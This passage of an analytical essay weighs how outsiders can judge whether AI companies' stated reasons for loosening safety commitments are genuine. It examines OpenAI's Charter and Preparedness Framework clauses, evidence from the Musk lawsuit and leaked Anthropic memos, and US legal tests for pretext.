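| Observable trigger | Partly. A "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" typically has "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" | Partly. A rival might "develop or release" a High or Critical system without "comparable safeguards" |
| Named judge | None | OpenAI itself, which has to "rigorously confirm" the trigger |
| Specified response | Mostly. OpenAI will "stop competing with and start assisting this project", with details left to "case-by-case agreements" | Barely. OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" |
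| Deadline | None | None |
| Public record | None | Promised. OpenAI has to "publicly acknowledge" any adjustment |

### Whether OpenAI still promises to step aside

The Charter requires an unusually demanding response, because OpenAI would have to give up the race it was founded to win. *Planning for AGI and beyond*, Altman's 2023 essay for OpenAI, lists the clause alongside the now abandoned cap on investors' profits as one of the ways OpenAI had tried to align its incentives with a good outcome.

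The trigger is much weaker than the response, because nobody can observe a rival's chance of building AGI within two years, and OpenAI can disqualify any rival by deciding that it isn't value-aligned. There is no public sign that OpenAI has ever invoked the clause. In September 2026 the obvious rival to assist was Anthropic, which Karpf thought was winning the race. OpenAI could have answered that nobody had a better-than-even chance, or that OpenAI itself was ahead, and no outsider could have proved it wrong.

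It isn't even clear that the promise still stands. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), OpenAI's April statement of the principles that guide its work, doesn't include it, and Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside. But Altman didn't say he was withdrawing the promise, and the Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June with the clause intact. The closest statement in the new principles is that OpenAI expects it will sometimes need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" on serious safety problems before it goes further.

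If the new principles replaced the old ones, OpenAI dropped its promise without explanation in the same document where Altman committed to being transparent about "when, how, and why our operating principles change." If they didn't, OpenAI is still bound by a promise that its chief executive left out of its guiding principles. A public record of the clause's status would show which is true.

### Whether OpenAI has loosened its safeguards

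Critics attacked the second clause as soon as it appeared. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reports that Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, said the clause foreshadowed a race to the bottom and showed that competitive pressure really governs the company's decisions. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with threats from advanced AI, said such a race was already speeding up.

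The line saying that OpenAI "may adjust our requirements" in response to a rival's release omits the conditions in the full clause. OpenAI must judge that the adjustment "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm", acknowledge it publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to prove that they are. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) summarized most of these conditions on the day the framework was released, so the company didn't hide them.

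But the limits constrain OpenAI less than they seem to. OpenAI only has to be more careful than the rival that triggered the clause, so if that rival is the least careful developer in the industry, the standard is very low. Each dangerous model that rivals release also makes the limit on overall risk easier to meet, because one more adds less to the danger. And under the full text, a rival can trigger the clause by developing a model it hasn't released, which outsiders may be unable to check.

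OpenAI may not need the clause. Another part of the framework says that its Safety Advisory Group, a panel of internal safety leaders, considers the "baseline risk from other deployments" when it judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. A rival's release could therefore lead the group to accept weaker safeguards without invoking the clause, and that part of the framework doesn't require a public acknowledgment. The group only makes recommendations, and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision.

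Some critics think the whole framework has this problem. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Zach Stein-Perlman found the new framework's structure more sensible than the old one's, but concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI doesn't say how confident it has to be that safeguards work. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) make the argument in the title of their paper, *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*.

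OpenAI doesn't appear to have invoked the clause, although it may have had the chance. The trigger had occurred by October 2026 if GLM-5.3, the Chinese model that Anthropic compared with Mythos, had High capability and weaker safeguards than OpenAI's models. OpenAI was tightening its requirements at the time. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes stronger safeguards since the attack on Hugging Face. This is modest evidence that OpenAI doesn't treat every careless rival as an excuse to loosen its requirements, though the attack gave it reason to tighten them anyway.

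OpenAI did less well on a smaller condition. In the 2025 framework, it wrote that it expected to update the document again before any of its models reached Critical capability. In August 2026 it said it was rewriting the framework, much of which dated back to 2023, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. On September 1, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI designated its first Critical model and linked to the announcement of the 2025 version, so the new framework seems not to have been ready. OpenAI broke no commitment, since it had only stated an expectation, but outsiders could see the miss because the expectation was tied to a clear trigger, a model reaching Critical capability.

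### The case for if-then commitments

In *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), Holden Karnofsky argued that developers should write their safety policies as conditions. If a model gains a certain dangerous capability, the developer must have certain protections in place or delay deployment or development until it does. His main example was a model that could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president and joined the company the following year, so he has an interest in how people judge such policies, but his argument can be assessed on its merits.

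A conditional commitment is appealing because people can agree on the condition without agreeing on how soon a dangerous model will arrive. Someone who thinks such a model is decades away gives up little by signing, because the demanding requirements apply only if she is wrong, and someone who expects it next year gets a plan and time to build the protections.

If-then commitments also provide evidence about motives, because they require the company to do something expensive when the trigger occurs. One such commitment in OpenAI's framework requires safeguards for models with Critical capability during development as well as before release. When OpenAI suspected in August 2026 that Astra had reached that level, it paused much of the related work until it could meet a tougher security standard. It had published the requirement 16 months earlier, so it didn't invent the requirement to justify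 the pause. But OpenAI said its changes that month were not solely a response to the Hugging Face breach, which implies that the breach was part of the reason.

### Rules written in ignorance

The obvious objection to fixing conditions early is that companies know least at the start. A threshold that looked sensible in 2023 may measure the wrong thing in 2026, and a company that sticks to it will delay harmless models or release dangerous ones. Altman makes a version of this argument in his principles, where he writes that the only way to meet an unpredictable future is to be ready to update. As an example, he says OpenAI's worry about releasing GPT-2's weights was "misplaced" in retrospect but led the company to its strategy of releasing models step by step and learning from each one.

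OpenAI was wrong about the danger of GPT-2, but attaching conditions to the release did no lasting harm, because the company had said it would revisit the decision after six months and did so. A mistaken condition need not be permanent if it includes a review date. Karnofsky also expected early commitments to be rough and to need revision.

Researchers who preregister their studies face the same difficulty. They often find that their planned analysis doesn't suit the data, and they may depart from the plan as long as they say so and report what the original plan would have shown. A company could likewise publish the old condition beside the new one and explain what it had learned. It would apply the new condition only to later models, so that nobody could rewrite a threshold in order to ship the model that had just crossed it. This delay is needed only for loosening a threshold, because that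 is usually what serves the company's interest. If a threshold turned out to be dangerously lax, the company should be able to tighten it at once.

### Conditions that are almost certain to be met

A company can satisfy all five requirements and still learn nothing from its condition. Suppose the invented company had promised to keep its safety test unless its competitors failed to adopt it by a certain date. The trigger is observable, and an auditor could judge whether it had been met. But if no competitor has shown any interest in the test, the company has effectively announced the date on which it will drop the test.

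Suppose an outsider knows that the company dropped the test, and thinks it equally likely that the company was following the evidence or its interest. How much she learns from finding that the published condition was met depends on how often it would be met in each case. A company that follows the evidence will usually wait for its condition to be met, though it may occasionally learn something it hadn't foreseen. A company that follows its interest will drop the test whether or not the condition is met, so the condition will have been met only by chance.

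| Condition (invented numbers) | Met, under updating | Met, under interest | Likelihood ratio if met | Probability of interest afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two laboratories find that the test misses dangerous models | 90% | 30% | 0.33 | 25% |
| Competitors fail to adopt the test | 99% | 95% | 0.96 | 49% |

The laboratories could easily have vindicated the test, so their failure to do so is evidence about why the company dropped it. If they had vindicated it and the company had dropped it anyway, the ratio would have been 70 divided by 10, or 7, and the probability that the company acted out of interest would have risen to 88%. The competitors were never likely to adopt the test, so she can learn almost nothing about the company's motive from the fact that they didn't.

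Some escape clauses don't mention competitors. Altman writes in his principles that OpenAI will err on the side of caution in deciding what users may do, "relaxing constraints with more evidence." More evidence of some kind always arrives, so unless OpenAI says what the evidence would have to show, outsiders can expect the constraints to loosen but can't tell when they should have stayed in place.

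An escape clause can still be honest. A company may believe that a safety rule achieves nothing if no other company follows it, and if it said so before it had an incentive to drop the rule, it didn't invent the belief afterwards. But its promise was then much weaker than an unconditional one from the start, and the company can't fairly take credit for it as if it were unconditional and later invoke the exception.

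The company's conduct in between is better evidence than the clause. If it published the method, helped competitors run the test and supported a law requiring it, that suggests it hoped they would adopt the test, because a company counting on their refusal had no reason to do any of this. Anthropic's safety policy also included conditions under which the company could revise it, and an outsider should ask how likely those conditions were when the company wrote them. She should judge this by what people expected at the time, because once a condition has been met, it is easy to believe that it was inevitable.

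## What leaked memos, court disclosure and insiders can show

Leaks, lawsuits and former employees sometimes reveal what a company's leaders wrote to each other while drafting an escape clause. Those messages make it easier to judge how likely the company thought it was to use the clause. People writing to colleagues may still bluff or flatter, but they are usually not preparing a public defense.

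Suppose that a week before the invented company dropped the safety test, its head of research wrote to the chief executive, "The new papers are thin, but they'll do." That would be strong evidence of pretext. If he had instead written, "I was wrong about this test," we could rule out pretext but not motivated reasoning.

### How to weigh a private record

1. Check that the author wrote it at the time. People who look back on a decision remember it in the light of what happened next.
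2. Check that the author took part in the decision. A colleague down the hall may only be repeating gossip.
3. Ask whether it hurts the author. As with statements against interest in court, an embarrassing admission is harder to explain as a performance.
4. Read the whole document, or at least the lines before and after the quotation.
5. Look for other records that agree with it, preferably by people who hadn't compared notes.

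How the record was found also matters. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1 in 500 messages from honest leaders would look damning on its own, and 1 in 100 from leaders who followed their interest. A damning message picked at random would then have a likelihood ratio of 5 in favor of interest. But an opponent's lawyer looks for damning messages. If she searches 1,000 messages, each independent of the others, she has an 86% chance of finding at least one damning message from honest leaders and is almost certain to find one from leaders who followed their interest. The ratio for finding at least one is therefore only about 1.2. The number of damning messages would be stronger evidence, since she should expect about two from honest leaders and ten from the others.

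### Greg Brockman's notes

Before trial in an American civil lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other and question witnesses under oath, a process called discovery. Lawyers then attach the most useful documents to their court filings, which are often public. Elon Musk's federal case against OpenAI, filed in August 2024, brought out thousands of pages of internal documents, according to CTech's *Inside the Musk-OpenAI trial*. They included private notes by Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president.

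FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* describes a September 2017 dispute among the founders over whether to create a for-profit company and who would control it. Musk, who gave OpenAI about $38 million in all, wrote on September 20 that he would stop funding it until the others made a firm commitment to stay. Sam Altman replied that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" Brockman sent word that he would also like to continue with the non-profit structure.

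On November 6, after talking with Ilya Sutskever, Brockman wrote that "we truly want the b-corp", meaning a for-profit company with a public mission. He added that they could not say they were committed to the nonprofit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie." He also thought it would be "pretty morally bankrupt" to convert OpenAI without Musk. Days later he wrote that "it would be nice to be making the billions." In January 2018 he was still telling Musk that OpenAI would try its best to remain a nonprofit. OpenAI announced its for-profit company in March 2019.

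In March 2025, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers called some of the founders' private emails "highly suggestive" but not enough by themselves to justify blocking OpenAI's restructuring, according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. OpenAI later asked her to decide the case without a trial, and she refused in January 2026. At that stage a judge has to view the evidence in the light most favorable to the other side, here Musk. She wrote that Brockman's notes "could be read to suggest" that he intended to deceive Musk, and let the fraud claim go forward.

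She had found only that a jury might read the notes that way, but Musk's lawyer Marc Toberoff told reporters that the ruling confirmed there was "substantial evidence" of "knowingly false assurances", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026).

### OpenAI's reading of the same notes

The day after the ruling, OpenAI published longer extracts and accused Musk of cherry-picking. The table compares what his lawyers quoted with the text in OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026).

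| What Musk's lawyers quoted | What else the notes contain | What this changes |
|---|---|---|
| Musk wanted OpenAI to remain "essentially" a philanthropic endeavor | Musk asked how to "transition from non-profit" to a B-corp or an ordinary company that was essentially philanthropic | Musk was considering a for-profit himself |
| The founders "truly want the b-corp" | Earlier that day, Sutskever had "some pref for b-corp" but could be happy with the nonprofit, and Altman's views were "weakly held" | The founders didn't all want it equally |
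| They could not say they were committed to the nonprofit | Brockman went on to draft something they could say, that they had concerns and wanted "to see the fundraising landscape" | He may have been working out how to avoid a lie |

OpenAI's reading of the last row is better than Musk's. Someone planning to deceive has little reason to note that he can't say something because it would be false. OpenAI says Musk had asked the others to "commit" by giving him two more board seats and agreeing not to quit for some time, and that they never accepted. *Personal diary of OpenAI's Brockman revealed to US jury in Musk lawsuit* (Yuan, 2026) reports that Brockman testified he had never committed to Musk to keep OpenAI a nonprofit.

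But the longer extracts don't explain everything. Brockman also predicted that if they converted OpenAI, Musk would "correctly" say they hadn't been honest about still wanting a for-profit without him. They could have hidden what they wanted without making a false promise. OpenAI answers that Musk and his staff knew what the founders preferred. Messages from Musk's side could show whether he and his staff knew the others wanted to go ahead without him.

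OpenAI was selective too, as it had been when it cut short Sutskever's 2016 email on openness. It left out the line about making the billions and a September entry in which Brockman asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" Court documents don't solve this problem, because judges depend on what the parties show them. Gonzalez Rogers's summary of the facts includes Musk's insistence on a "philanthropic endeavor" but not his question about moving to a for-profit. In *OpenAI #16*, Mowshowitz found Altman's account of the split more accurate than Musk's, although he doubts Altman's candor on other matters.

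### What the notes show about OpenAI's reasons

The notes support OpenAI's claim that it needed capital. Shivon Zilis, who worked for Musk and acted as his link to OpenAI, asked how the founders would raise billions in a nonprofit. Musk told them donors would "run to the hills" when they saw the $10 billion figure. The concern was about later years, since Brockman thought OpenAI needed at most $150 million for 2018 and that more money wouldn't yet speed it up. Still, the founders worried in private about the same problem OpenAI later cited in public, so the need for capital was probably not a pretext.

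Brockman's notes also show two less flattering motives, that he wanted to be free of Musk and that he wanted to be rich. Nobody can tell from one man's notes whether the founders would have chosen a for-profit that gave them no shares. List suggests that a company's belief is whatever guides its actions. If so, OpenAI had not yet decided against the nonprofit in November 2017, because it kept trying to raise money as one.

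At the trial in spring 2026, Brockman said he had meant that a billion dollars would make the "blood, sweat and tears" worthwhile, according to Local News Matters. He agreed he had put no money into the for-profit and that his stake was worth close to $30 billion. Musk's lawyer Steven Molo asked whether he had given back the extra $29 billion, and he conceded he hadn't. Brockman couldn't have known in 2017 what his shares would be worth, so his wish for a billion dollars is better evidence of his motives at the time than the fortune he eventually made.

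Another document in the case is a March 2018 email in which Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wondered whether "the big OpenAI donors" knew that Altman was planning a commercial venture. His doubts are credible because Microsoft stood to gain from working with OpenAI. But he had no part in OpenAI's decision and was only guessing what the donors knew.

In February 2022, Altman shared a plan with Microsoft that aimed, in part, to remove the nonprofit from formal control "to mitigate private benefit risk", apparently the legal risk of a charity enriching private parties. When OpenAI publicly reversed course in December 2024 and proposed a standalone for-profit, it emphasized its need for capital. That need may have been real, but OpenAI's leaders had wanted to loosen the nonprofit's control for almost three years. An outsider who knew only the public explanation would have thought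 the idea was much newer than it was.

### What the verdict decided

Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reported that on May 18, 2026, a nine-member jury unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. Before the trial, the case against OpenAI had narrowed to two claims, breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, according to Fortune (2026). Musk had three years to bring the first and two to bring the second. International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) lists the cutoffs as August 2021 and August 2022, with November 2021 for a third claim. The jurors decided that any harm to Musk had come before those dates.

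The jurors answered only the questions about timing, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026). Their verdict was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the claims. Neither she nor the jury decided whether OpenAI's leaders had broken a promise, let alone why. The fraud claim, for which Brockman's intentions mattered most, was no longer part of the case.

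Both sides still said they had been proved right. OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt said the finding confirmed that the lawsuit was a "hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor" (Gold and Delouya, 2026, *Musk loses case against OpenAI*). Musk, who announced an appeal, wrote that Altman and Brockman had certainly stolen a charity and that "the only question is WHEN they did it!" But Musk could have missed the deadline whether or not the founders had been honest, so the verdict should not have made an unsure outsider any surer of OpenAI's motives, although the documents may have.

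### Dario Amodei's message on Gulf investment

Leaks give outsiders fewer documents than lawsuits do, but often much sooner. On July 20, 2025, Amodei told Anthropic's staff in a Slack message that the company would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. *WIRED* obtained the message, and other outlets were quoting it within days.

The compromise described in The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* was something of a reversal. According to the same article, Amodei had argued that democracies must "set the terms by which powerful AI is brought into the world". Anthropic had also reportedly refused Saudi money, as The American Bazaar noted.

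According to *Anthropic to Seek Gulf state Investments* (Oladimeji, 2025), Amodei told his staff that the Middle East had "$100B or more" of capital and that it would be "substantially harder to stay on the frontier" without it. He admitted that taking the money would enrich "dictators", called this "a real downside", and wrote that he wished Anthropic weren't in this position.

One can read the message as a candid change of mind. Frontier AI had become much more expensive, and Amodei told his staff about the decision's downsides as well as its benefits. If Anthropic can make AI safer only by staying at the frontier, as he believes, then the cost of staying there is relevant to the decision. Someone who held that belief but owned no Anthropic stock might have agreed with him. He also wanted the investment to be purely financial, to keep the investors from setting the terms.

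The case for rationalization starts with his claim that it is hard to run a company on the principle that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success". This is true, but his earlier principle was about who controls AI, and he made the objection easier to dismiss by stating it in such an extreme form. Purely financial investors can also gain influence if the company hopes they will invest again. Futurism's *So Much for Ethical AI* took the message as evidence that Anthropic's leaders had abandoned the values they used to advertise.

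Amodei openly gave money as the reason, so pretext is unlikely. His frankness is weaker evidence against motivated reasoning, because Kunda's subjects needed a justification that would satisfy a neutral observer, and admitting a drawback makes a memo more persuasive. In the published extracts, Amodei also gave no new evidence that Gulf governments had become safer partners. He therefore seems more likely to have openly set aside a principle to raise capital than to have changed his mind about it. We can't tell whether he did so for Anthropic's mission or its profits, because both required it to stay at the frontier. It would help to know whether Anthropic turned down any Gulf money that came with conditions.

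A message to a whole company is also only partly private. Amodei had to persuade employees who might object, and any of them could pass the message to a reporter. In early March 2026 The Information published details of a 1,600-word memo about the Pentagon dispute five days after he sent it to staff. He had stayed calm in public but was scathing about OpenAI in the memo. He later said it didn't reflect his considered views and, according to Fortune (2026), explained that he had written it within hours of a chaotic series of announcements.

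Amodei's explanation is plausible, since people write things in anger that they don't believe a week later. But he would also have reason to give it if the memo did reflect his views. After two leaks, he must expect reporters to read whatever he sends to all his staff, so his future messages to them will be weaker evidence of what he thinks in private.

### Whether Anthropic promised not to push the frontier

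Sometimes the only record of a private statement is what people remember hearing. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024 and advertised it as better than rival models, some people in the AI safety community accused it of breaking a promise not to push the frontier of AI capabilities. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer on AI, had both left conversations with Amodei believing that Anthropic intended to hold back. Others said Anthropic employees had told them the same, but wouldn't name the employees.

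Anthropic's defenders pointed out that nobody had produced a written promise. The closest public text was a remark in a blog post that the company did not wish to advance the rate of AI progress, which is weaker than a commitment not to. People who feared an AI race may also have heard what they hoped to hear. Any employees who gave assurances may have been describing their own expectations rather than company policy.

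The critics replied that it would be odd for so many people to misunderstand different speakers in the same way over several years, especially when the misunderstanding helped Anthropic. This argument is weaker if the listeners had discussed Anthropic with each other or all wanted a cautious company to exist. Most of the accounts also appeared after Claude 3, when people were already asking whether Anthropic had broken its word, and people can misremember a vague intention as a promise.

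People at Anthropic probably encouraged the belief, but it is much less clear that the company made a commitment. Emails or notes from before the release would help settle this. If Anthropic only had an intention, the company could drop it without breaking its word, but it still owed an explanation to anyone who had joined or supported the company because of that intention.

### Former employees and sworn witnesses

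Insiders can describe meetings that left no documents. But they may have a grievance or money at stake, and most see only part of a company. An outsider should separate what insiders saw from what they concluded about other people's motives. For example, a safety researcher may know that her team didn't get the computers it asked for, but not know what else the company needed them for.

Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's team for controlling superhuman AI, wrote when he resigned in May 2024 that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He knew firsthand about his own team's struggles for computing power, but less about the reasons for the company's other choices. He joined Anthropic, a competitor, later that month, so he had a reason to think badly of OpenAI. Until that month, OpenAI had used its exit agreements to threaten departing employees with the loss of equity they had already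 earned if they wouldn't promise not to criticize the company. Other former employees' silence was therefore poor evidence that they disagreed with him.

Witnesses at the Musk trial risked prosecution if they lied. Five of them described Altman as dishonest, and he admitted under cross-examination to having "told the occasional lie", according to The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*. Fortune (2026) reported that he also testified that he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson". Sutskever said he had spent months gathering evidence of what he called Altman's pattern of deception, but he had helped remove Altman as chief executive in November 2023 and so had his own decision to defend. Testimony about Altman's character is a reason to seek corroboration for his explanations, but it doesn't show why OpenAI changed its structure.

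Zilis had reason to favor Musk. She is an executive at his companies and the mother of four of his children, yet her testimony didn't support his account of OpenAI's founding commitments. That makes it stronger evidence than the same testimony from one of Altman's friends would have been.

Giving up money makes a departing employee more credible, but only about her own beliefs. Suppose a researcher at the invented company quit shortly before her shares vested and warned that AI could kill everyone. Giving up the shares would be good evidence that she was sincere. But if the chief executive had said the same thing in public, her warning wouldn't contradict the company's account of its beliefs. To help explain why the company dropped its safety test, she would have to describe how its leaders reached the decision and what evidence they had seen.

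## How courts test whether a stated reason is a pretext

Few employers admit to firing someone for an illegal reason, and often no witness heard them decide. American courts have spent half a century working out how to judge an organization's stated reason without direct evidence of its motive. Their best-known method comes from employment law, and they use a related one to review the reasons government agencies give.

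### The three steps of an employment case

Suppose a trucking company fires Daniel, a Black dispatcher, after nine years. He sues for race discrimination under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, but he has no email showing that race was the reason. A court would usually analyze his case in three steps that come from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *McDonnell Douglas Corp. v. Green* (1973). In that case, Percy Green, a Black mechanic, applied to an aircraft maker that had laid him off. The company said it rejected him because he had taken part in an illegal protest against it.

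1. The employee makes an initial showing. Green had to show that he belonged to a racial minority, that he was qualified for a job the company was trying to fill, that it rejected him, and that it went on looking for people with his qualifications. Daniel can show that he did his job well and that a white dispatcher replaced him. This doesn't prove much, but it rules out some common innocent explanations, such as that the company no longer needed a dispatcher.
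2. The employer gives its reason. Daniel's company says he claimed expenses for trips he never made. Under the U.S. Supreme Court's *Texas Department of Community Affairs v. Burdine* (1981), it only has to explain this clearly and offer some evidence for it. It doesn't have to prove that the expenses were its real reason.
3. The employee tries to prove pretext. Daniel has to persuade the judge or jury that the company didn't really fire him over the expenses, and that it fired him because of his race.

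The second step forces the company to commit to a specific reason, though it may look too easy for employers. Daniel then knows what he has to disprove.

### The evidence courts accept

Daniel will have to rely on circumstantial evidence. Courts accept several kinds, and some of the leading cases are about juries and zoning, where judges also have to look for hidden motives.

Suppose the company told the state unemployment office that it had eliminated Daniel's job, and mentioned the expenses only after he sued. In *Foster v. Chatman* (2016), the Supreme Court treated shifting explanations as a sign of pretext. A Georgia prosecutor had struck several Black people from a jury, which he could legally do for almost any reason except race. He first stressed that one man's son was close to the defendant's age, and later said the real problem was the man's church. Adding detail to a first explanation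 doesn't count as shifting, but Daniel's company did shift, because it can't have eliminated a job that it then filled.

Daniel had also complained about racist remarks three weeks before he lost his job, and Title VII forbids employers to punish such complaints. Close timing can be evidence of retaliation, but the Supreme Court held in *Clark County School District v. Breeden* (2001) that it is enough by itself only if the events are "very close". The 20-month gap in that case was no evidence of retaliation. The Court also held that an employer may go ahead with something it was already considering when the employee sued. If a memo shows that Daniel's manager planned to fire him a month before he complained, the three-week gap is almost worthless as evidence of retaliation.

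The best evidence is often a comparator, someone who did much the same thing and was treated better. In *McDonnell Douglas*, the U.S. Supreme Court said it would be especially relevant if the company had kept or hired white workers who took part in similar illegal acts. Daniel would look for a white dispatcher who padded his expenses and got only a warning.

The Supreme Court used such comparisons extensively in *Flowers v. Mississippi* (2019). Over Curtis Flowers's six trials, prosecutors struck 41 of the 42 Black prospective jurors they could have struck. At the sixth trial, they asked the five Black prospective jurors they struck 145 questions in total, and the eleven seated white jurors 12. They said they struck one woman partly because she knew several witnesses, but they had accepted white jurors who also knew witnesses. The Court didn't require Flowers to find a white juror who matched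 her in every respect. Under that requirement, a prosecutor could defeat any comparison by pointing to a small difference, and an AI company could do the same if its stated reasons were tested that way.

Departures from normal procedure are also evidence of pretext. If the company's handbook promises a hearing before any dismissal and Daniel didn't get one, the manager may have feared what a hearing would reveal. This principle comes from *Village of Arlington Heights v. Metropolitan Housing Development Corp.* (1977), in which a Chicago suburb refused to rezone land for racially integrated housing. The Supreme Court found no proof of a racial motive, partly because the village had followed its usual procedures and had zoned the land for single-family houses for years. It said the case would have been very different if the village had suddenly changed the zoning after learning of the plans.

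### What follows from a false reason

Even if Daniel convinces the jury that nobody at the company cared about his expenses, he may still lose. In *St. Mary's Honor Center v. Hicks* (1993), a trial judge disbelieved the reasons a Missouri halfway house gave for firing Melvin Hicks, a Black supervisor, but thought his boss might simply have disliked him. The U.S. Supreme Court held that a judge or jury who disbelieves the employer may infer discrimination but doesn't have to.

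Some lower courts took this to mean that employees always needed further proof of discrimination. In *Reeves v. Sanderson Plumbing Products* (2000), the Supreme Court said they usually don't. A jury had found that a company fired Roger Reeves, aged 57, because of his age. The Court upheld the verdict, reasoning that people often lie to cover up guilt and that the employer is in the best position to give the real reason. An employee can still lose if the record clearly shows another lawful motive.

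Likelihood ratios show why both rulings make sense. Suppose, with invented numbers, that employers who discriminate give a false reason 80% of the time, and employers who don't discriminate give one 20% of the time, perhaps to hide a feud or spare someone embarrassment. A juror who finds the employer's reason false should then multiply the odds of discrimination by 4. A juror who started out thinking discrimination was 50% likely should end at 80%, but one who started at 10% should reach only 31%.

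A false reason for an AI company's reversal leaves the same doubt about the real one. If the invented company didn't drop its safety test because of the research, it may have done so for money. It may also have done so because the test exposed a security flaw it couldn't discuss, or to settle a quarrel between two executives.

### Honest mistakes

Now suppose Daniel never padded his expenses, but the accounting software mixed up two drivers' trips and his manager believed the report. Many courts would say the company's reason was mistaken but not pretextual, because they ask whether the employer honestly believed it. In *Kariotis v. Navistar* (1997), a company fired a woman on disability leave after watching surveillance video and concluding that she was faking. The federal appeals court in Chicago ruled for the company without deciding whether she was faking.

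This honest-belief rule keeps courts from punishing employers for ordinary errors, but it also protects a manager who disliked Daniel, wanted the report to be true and therefore never checked it. If he sincerely believed the report, his reason was not a pretext, even if he would have checked the same report about someone he liked. Because pretext tests examine whether the employer believed the stated reason, they are much better at detecting lies than self-deception.

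A sincere belief in the stated reason does not always protect an employer. In *Smith v. Chrysler* (1998), the federal appeals court in Cincinnati required the employer to show that it had reasonably relied on particular facts available at the time. A manager who ignored an obvious error in the report might fail that test, however sincere he was. The appeals court in Boston went further in *Thomas v. Eastman Kodak* (1999), holding that Title VII covers decisions that result from unthinking bias as well as conscious bias. An employee who relies on that ruling still has to prove the bias, and good comparators are often the only way to prove it.

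An honest decision-maker can also depend on a biased subordinate. In *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011), supervisors who resented an employee's duties as an Army reservist gave bad reports of him, and a personnel executive who didn't share their grudge relied on those reports to fire him. The Supreme Court held that an employer can be liable in such a case. Similarly, the chief executive of the invented AI company might honestly trust a summary of the testing research, even though the product team that wrote it had left out the studies it didn't like. His sincerity wouldn't show that the company had changed its mind because of the evidence.

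### The census question

Courts also examine the reasons behind government policies, which are more like a company's policies than a dismissal is. In March 2018 Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross announced that the 2020 census would ask people whether they were citizens. He said the Justice Department had requested the question because it needed better data to enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters.

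But internal records showed that Ross had wanted the question since soon after he took office in early 2017. His staff looked for another agency to request it, and he eventually approached the attorney general himself. After the Justice Department made its request, it showed little interest in other ways of getting the data. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court concluded by five votes to four that the voting rights explanation "seems to have been contrived". The government dropped the question two weeks later.

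The Court had also found that Ross could reasonably have chosen to add the question on the evidence before him. He lost because the reason he gave wasn't his real one, though it might have been good enough if it were. Judging a company's new policy is likewise separate from judging why the company adopted it.

The majority accepted that officials may arrive with a preference, and may have political motives they don't mention. Ross would not have lost just because he wanted the question early on. The Court relied on the whole sequence, in which his department decided what it wanted and then recruited someone to supply a reason. The equivalent at an AI company would be an email from executives who had already decided to drop a test, asking an outside laboratory to recommend dropping it.

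### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

In 2026, two courts reviewed the Pentagon's reasons for designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk and reached different results. The Pentagon made the designation after Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for every lawful purpose. It relied on two statutes, and Anthropic challenged the use of each in a different court.

On August 27, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California struck down one of the Pentagon's designations of Anthropic in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The statute behind that designation covers the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage military systems. Lin ruled that the Pentagon had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, and that the Pentagon's stated reasons appeared pretextual. Citing the census case, she wrote that agencies must "offer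 genuine justifications for important decisions". Much of her evidence was similar to the evidence in Daniel's case.

| Kind of evidence | What Lin found |
|---|---|
| Timing | Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the designation on Friday, February 27. Emil Michael, an under secretary, wrote the four-page memo justifying it the following Monday |
| Shifting explanations | On March 17 Michael warned that Anthropic might shut off Claude during a military operation. A week later he discussed only the risk from updates to the model |
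| Departures from procedure | The Pentagon's rules called for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic, wrote it instead |
| Inconsistent conduct | The day after the designation became final, Michael emailed Anthropic that they were "very close" to a deal |

The email is less damning if a contract could have removed the danger. But the government told Lin it feared Anthropic might secretly alter Claude whatever its contract said, and an official who believed that had little reason to want a deal.

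Lin also relied on Hegseth having acted the day after Amodei publicly refused the Pentagon's terms. This evidence is weaker because Hegseth had already threatened the designation on February 24 and set a deadline of February 27, and under *Breeden*, carrying out an existing plan isn't evidence of retaliation. But the dispute had been in the news since January, and Lin found no sign that anyone at the Pentagon had called Anthropic a supply-chain risk before then.

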